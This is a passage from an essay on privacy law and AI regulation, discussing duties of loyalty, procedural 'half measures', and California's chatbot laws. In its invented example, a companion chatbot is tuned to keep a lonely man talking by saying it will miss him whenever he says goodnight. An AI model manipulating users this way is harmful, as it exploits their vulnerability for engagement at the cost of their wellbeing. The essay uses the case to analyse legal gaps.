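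A duty of loyalty is paternalistic, as Richards and Hartzog admit. Some people would like advertising based on surveillance, and a best-interests rule might deny it to them. Their main safeguard is to limit the duty to the extent of a person's exposure to the company. A dating app would have to look after its users' interests in the matches it offers and the data it collects, but not in unrelated parts of their lives, such as whether they brush their teeth.

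The law could presume that certain practices are disloyal and require the company to prove that they are fair. Targeted advertising could continue only in a changed form, since an advertisement might be loyal if it were chosen to serve the user but would not be if it were chosen to please the advertiser.

Richards and Hartzog want this duty to supplement data protection law, partly because data also reach companies that people have never heard of. They argue that large data brokers should be among the companies that owe the strictest duty, which is odd, because they also concede that a relational duty may not bind brokers at all. Their solution is a chain of contracts in which each company that passes on data must bind the recipient to protect the data.

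### Is the duty too vague?

Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, responded to critics who called a duty of loyalty unnecessary, unworkable, too individualistic and too vague. On vagueness, they argued that courts have clarified the broad standard of negligence over time, and that a company unsure what the duty prohibits will act more cautiously.

Waldman, however, found that the companies he studied used unclear rules, such as "privacy by design", to interpret the law in their own favour. A vague duty of loyalty could likewise end up as a loyalty policy, a training course and an annual audit. The proposed presumptions would reduce this risk because they name particular practices and make the company justify them.

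Cohen doubts that talk of trust adds much. To make sure her office chair doesn't collapse, for example, she thinks it is more useful for a lawyer to ask about materials and manufacturing standards than about her relationship with the manufacturer. She would write concrete design requirements and have regulators audit and stress-test companies, as they do banks. This supports Hartzog's work on design more than his work on loyalty. But a general duty would still be useful against tricks that no company has tried yet, because nobody can write a specification for them.

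### Can a platform serve its users and its shareholders?

In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect data as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who is legally required to act in another person's interests. In 2019 Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized the idea. They pointed out that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit when it exploits its users. They expected lawmakers to resolve this conflict by keeping the new duties too mild to threaten profits. Companies could then give up a few bad practices, call themselves trustworthy and otherwise carry on as before, while efforts to break them up lost political support.

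Richards and Hartzog replied that the law often ranks competing loyalties. A partner in a law firm owes duties to the other partners, for example, but must sometimes put clients first. They would put users ahead of shareholders. A federal statute could require this regardless of state corporate law, just as the federal minimum wage overrides weaker state rules even though it costs shareholders money. They also thought Congress could pursue both privacy and competition reform.

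This deals with the legal conflict, but Khan and Pozen's political prediction is harder to dismiss. The Data Care Act, a 2019 Senate bill, included a "duty of loyalty" that would have barred online services from using data to benefit themselves to a user's detriment, but only if the use caused foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or was unexpected and "highly offensive". The bill might well have allowed the fitness app to advertise to unhappy users.

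### What legislatures have enacted

As of late 2026, no American legislature appears to have enacted a general duty of loyalty like the one Richards and Hartzog proposed. Congress was still arguing over a draft privacy law in June, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Four more states passed general privacy laws in the first half of the year, but Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) describes them as largely following the framework other states already use. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) sorts chatbot bills and laws under about twenty headings, none of which is loyalty.

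California imposed a duty of care on social media platforms in 2026 as part of a set of laws on children's privacy and safety, according to the law firm Covington. A duty of care generally requires a company to avoid causing unreasonable harm. A duty of loyalty would also stop it from enriching itself at its users' expense, even when this causes no such harm.

Some legislatures have been more willing to adopt the outright limits that Hartzog recommended in 2019. In May 2026, Connecticut banned the sale of people's precise location data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Law Bans Location Data Sales, Targets Data Brokers* (2026). California's legislature passed a wider ban covering location, biometric and other sensitive data, but the governor vetoed it, calling a categorical ban "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

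## The case against procedural rules for AI, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Hartzog testified to a US Senate subcommittee considering legislation on artificial intelligence. He headed one part of his written testimony "AI half-measures are important, but inadequate", which echoes the title of his 2017 article. As in the article, he argued that lawmakers need such measures, but that if they stop there, people will stay exposed while believing that the law protects them.

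Hartzog's 2017 article criticized principles for handling personal data, while his testimony criticized four popular proposals for AI: transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles and individual control. Transparency and individual control closely resemble some of the FIPs, so his earlier criticisms apply to them fairly directly. He needed new arguments about bias and corporate ethics.

### Four half measures

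Hartzog, Neil Richards, Ryan Durrie and Jordan Francis expanded the testimony into *Against AI Half Measures*, a draft dated 2025. They define a half measure as one that is not forceful or decisive enough for the risks of AI. Many half measures are procedural, and others are too narrow or lack real enforcement.

Hartzog and his co-authors object to transparency on the grounds that seeing how a system works does not give anyone the power to change it. They draw on the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who listed ten limits of transparency. For example, a company can hide a damaging fact among thousands of harmless ones, and even the engineers behind a machine-learning system may be unable to explain its results. Hartzog and his co-authors want lawmakers to ask what any disclosure rule will reveal, how that will help anyone understand the system, and what will change as a result.

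Reducing bias is worthwhile, they argue, but people disagree about what makes a system fair, and companies left to choose a definition will often pick a self-serving one. Some laws don't even require a result. For example, a 2023 California law requires an inventory of the state's high-risk automated systems, including a description of the measures against bias, "if any". An unbiased system can also be more dangerous than a biased one. Facial recognition that worked equally well on every ethnic group would be a better tool for a government that wanted to track protesters.

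They are harsher about the ethical principles that companies write for themselves, many of which have roots in human rights law and the FIPs. They call transparency and bias reduction "foundational and stackable", meaning that lawmakers can build on them, but they consider voluntary codes ineffective because companies readily promise to avoid things they never planned to do and say nothing about the dubious products that make them money. Their evidence is a handful of news reports, such as one about technology firms laying off their ethics staff. These reports show that codes can fail, but not how often.

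The case against relying on individuals mostly repeats Hartzog's older criticisms of control but adds a point about ownership. Some bills would give people property rights in their creative work, name or likeness. A painter whose pictures a company used to train an image generator might get compensation under such a right, if she could identify the use, but the right would not help someone whose job application an AI system had unfairly rejected.

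Hartzog and colleagues would start instead with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that people cannot sign away. They would add design rules, liability for companies whose tools help others to deceive people, and a right for individuals to sue. They would also ban some practices outright:

- software that claims to detect people's emotions
- facial recognition without firm limits on its use
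- police use of software to predict crime
- identifying people from a distance in social spaces by their faces or other physical traits
- rating people on their social behaviour
- hiring and firing with no human involved

They argue at length only against facial recognition, and the other bans need more defence. A ban on fully automated hiring also needs a careful definition, or an employer could evade it by having a manager approve every rejection without reading it.

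Even a duty of care can become a procedural rule. The essay praises a Connecticut bill that would have required reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The bill passed the state senate in 2024 but died under threat of a veto. Courts would have presumed that a company took reasonable care if it had completed the required assessments, notices and risk policies, though an opponent could have rebutted the presumption. Waldman had warned about this use of paperwork as proof of compliance.

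### Why disclosure may weaken over time

In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), Hartzog's two truths are that industry will take everything it can, which he calls extraction, and that people will get used to it, which he calls normalisation. The lie is that companies will do this for people's benefit, when in fact they serve themselves, which he calls self-dealing.

Hartzog's examples of extraction include video doorbells, which at first showed the area in front of the door. Companies now add facial recognition with a range of a mile and a half. He also argues that one company's restraint achieves little. Google held back facial recognition because it thought the technology too dangerous, but Clearview AI and PimEyes went ahead anyway.

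Hartzog's conclusion that data collection only grows is too strong. He notes in a footnote that Meta shut down Facebook's facial recognition system and deleted more than a billion face prints. But Meta would not rule out using the technology in its glasses one day, so this exception may not last.

Normalisation is the most important of the three for procedural rules. Disclosure protects people only if somebody objects to what a company discloses, and people stop objecting to things they see every day. They may also decide that a practice is fine because everyone else seems to accept it. Legal protection often depends on what privacy people reasonably expect, so each small intrusion can weaken the protection against the next one. This goes further than Hartzog's earlier complaint that people lack the time to manage their settings, because even someone with unlimited time might gradually accept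 more intrusion.

Defenders of new technology often call such worries a moral panic, since people once found caller ID and Facebook's News Feed creepy and many now like them. Hartzog accepts that some fears will prove unfounded, but replies that people can also get used to harmful things. He is right, but getting used to a technology doesn't show that it is harmful, so lawmakers still need another way to distinguish technologies like caller ID from those like facial recognition.

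Hartzog calls it self-dealing when a company uses its advantage over people to benefit itself at their expense. He doesn't deny that people will benefit from AI, but he argues that companies will choose what to build according to what is profitable.

Hartzog proposes duties, design rules, defaults and outright bans, which he calls "data dead ends". One default, borrowed from the GDPR, would require companies to have a lawful ground for processing data, although he and Richards criticised the regulation in 2021. The bans would cover some collection as well as use. Cate wanted the law to focus on harmful uses and largely ignore collection, but Hartzog thinks merely holding the data gives a company power over people.

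### Who decides for society?

Hartzog and Daniel Solove wrote a paper on Franz Kafka, whose characters are trapped in bureaucracies and often make choices that hurt them. Hartzog explained the paper in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*. Hartzog and Solove contrast an "individual control model" of privacy with a "societal structure model". Under the second, lawmakers decide what protection everyone needs and place obligations on companies, regardless of what each user has agreed to.

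A person might sensibly let an app record one visit to a pharmacy. Three months of location data would reveal far more about that person's life, and something about other people's lives too, but someone who clicks "agree" to one request at a time is never asked to consider what the combined record reveals.

Hendrix asked who would choose society's values. Hartzog conceded that distrust of policymakers is one of the better features of the control model. He answered that lawmakers should build on values that the law already protects, such as honesty and equality, and that people should keep some choices above a guaranteed minimum. This answer is good when a company deceives its users but less helpful when people openly disagree, as they do about facial recognition, because valuing honesty and equality does not settle whether to ban it.

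Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, shifted the focus further from individuals to institutions. Jessica Silbey is a law professor at Boston University, where Hartzog also teaches. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they argue that AI reduces transparency, cooperation and accountability in the rule of law, higher education, the free press and civic life. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, reports their view that the design of AI systems, and not necessarily their misuse, makes them fundamentally incompatible with these institutions.

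If they are right, individual consent hardly matters. Every student at a university could knowingly agree to use an essay-writing tool, and the university could still become worse at teaching people to think. This claim is much bolder than the one about half measures. In the earlier essay, Hartzog and his co-authors said that lawmakers should not reflexively ban AI "en masse" and that it could help scientists. The bolder claim is also hard to test. Polls have shown trust in institutions falling year after year, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. It would be difficult to tell how much of any further decline was due to AI.

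### A companion chatbot, as an illustration

In an invented example, a company sells a chatbot that acts as a friend. The company tells customers that they are talking to software, explains what it records, asks for consent, encrypts the conversations and deletes them on request. Its engineers have also tuned the chatbot to make conversations last as long as possible. One customer is a lonely man who lives by himself. Whenever he says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will miss him and asks another question, and he now talks to it for four hours a night.

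The table applies the eight OECD principles to this company.

| Principle | What it would catch | What it misses here |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Secretly recording other people in the room | The man volunteers what he says |
| Data quality | A profile with errors or irrelevant details | An accurate profile makes it easier to keep him talking |
| Purpose specification | Collecting conversations for no stated reason | "To make conversations more engaging" is a stated reason |
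| Use limitation | Selling his conversations to an insurer without consent | The company uses them only for the purpose it stated |
| Security safeguards | A leak of his conversations | The danger comes from the company's own product |
| Openness | Keeping the records secret | The company is open about its data, and he could know about the tuning and still stay |
| Individual participation | Refusing to show him his data or correct it | He can erase everything and start again the next night |
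| Accountability | Having nobody responsible for the other seven principles | The company can show that it follows them |

Collection limitation comes closest to helping, because it requires fair methods. A regulator could argue that faking affection is an unfair way to obtain someone's secrets. But that would at most restrict what the company records, and a version that stored nothing could keep the man up just as late.

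A design rule would address the behaviour directly, for example by forbidding a companion chatbot from discouraging a user who is trying to leave. An inspector could test this by saying goodnight a thousand times and reading the replies. But the engineers could switch to a tactic the rule did not mention, such as a bedtime story that always stops at an exciting moment.

A duty of loyalty would cover both tricks. Hartzog and colleagues recommend the wording of a 2023 Senate bill, under which a company may not design technology in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person" regarding that person's experience on its platform. A violation would be hard to prove, because the company could say that the man was lonelier before he had the chatbot, and it might be right. The case against the company would be much stronger if it had run a trial, found that heavy users slept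 less and saw fewer friends, and kept the design because it sold more subscriptions.

### What procedure can do

The best argument for procedural rules is that a court would need to see that trial. An assessment duty could make the company measure what long conversations do to people, which it might otherwise prefer not to know, and a record-keeping duty could stop it from destroying the results. A privacy notice is written for the user, but the lonely man doesn't have to read the assessment as long as a regulator, a researcher or his lawyer can.

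Hartzog largely accepts this. He told the senators that procedural protections are not "wholly ineffective" but need substantive rules behind them. He also asked for better protection for whistleblowers and for researchers who investigate AI systems, which would reveal information that companies prefer to keep private. He was less careful in *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, where he recommended his four remedies "instead of" transparency and consent, although those remedies would be hard to enforce without some transparency.

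Some procedures also protect people directly. The half-measures essay welcomes a Minnesota proposal to let people contest the result when a company uses profiling to make an important decision about them. If a lender rejected an applicant because of a mistaken prediction, the applicant could get the decision changed. A right to contest works best when there is a decision to challenge and a standard to judge it by. The man with the chatbot has neither, since nobody has refused him anything.

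The claim that procedure cannot govern AI is too broad. Procedure alone works poorly when a product does what its maker intends and the intention is the problem. It is better at exposing mistakes, and it can supply evidence for prohibitions. That evidence will be poor if companies assess themselves and nobody checks, so who does the assessment matters as much as whether it is required.

### Would new rules protect the largest companies?

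In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, objects to writing laws for particular technologies at all. He finds a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. He calls his article a defence of "doing less".

Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as the law of fraud, contract and compensation for injury, and let judges apply it case by case. He argues that legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, so they risk fixing early designs in law, and that agency rules are slow and difficult to update. He also argues that large companies have more to gain from shaping a rule than any ordinary voter does, so firms like Google and Facebook are likely to influence the rules meant to restrain them, and new competitors can struggle to comply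 with the resulting law.

Part of this argument supports Hartzog's. If large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, then requiring impact assessments and audits probably entrenches the large ones. Hartzog also shares Dickinson's preference for general standards. In his essay with Richards and colleagues, he accepts that technology-specific rules may become outdated, and points to the FTC's broad powers over unfair and deceptive practices, which have survived for most of a century. A duty of loyalty would likewise apply to a chatbot, a social network or a technology not yet invented.

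Hartzog and Dickinson disagree about whether existing law is enough. Hartzog argues that the ordinary duty of care has been inconsistent and often ineffective against digital products. The chatbot example supports him, because the company has told no lies and kept its contract, and a court might see no injury it could compensate. Dickinson could answer that judges will extend the old principles if such cases turn out to be serious. That may happen, but the first users harmed would have to wait for it.

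Hartzog has more trouble defending licences and a new federal agency, both of which he suggested to the Senate in 2023. A licence is a barrier to entry by design, and a large company can afford the application. OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for a new AI agency a few months earlier, which fits Dickinson's prediction that incumbents will want a part in making the rules. The later essay still presents licensing as an option, but also says lawmakers can fund existing regulators now. Outright bans are easier to defend on this point because they bind the largest and newest companies equally. A limit on data collection might even help newcomers, since part of the biggest firms' advantage comes from the data they already hold.

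### Two California laws

Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 show how far legislators have moved from disclosure to design. Assembly Bill 2013 is almost entirely a disclosure law. It requires the developer of a generative AI system available to Californians to publish a summary of the system's training data, including where the data came from, whether they include personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

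Senate Bill 243, which the state enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is not one. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least 1,000 dollars per violation.

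Under the first law, the lonely man would learn what kinds of text the developer used to train his chatbot, which has little to do with his problem. The second would protect him better if he became suicidal. But neither would stop the company from tuning the chatbot to prolong his conversations. If he were fifteen, he would get a reminder after three hours, which he could ignore.

An early version of the companion chatbot bill came much closer to Hartzog's position. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage people to use a chatbot more. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed but kept a requirement that operators report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those reports could help the state judge whether the suicide protocols work, but they will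 not show how long people talk to the chatbots or what keeps them talking.
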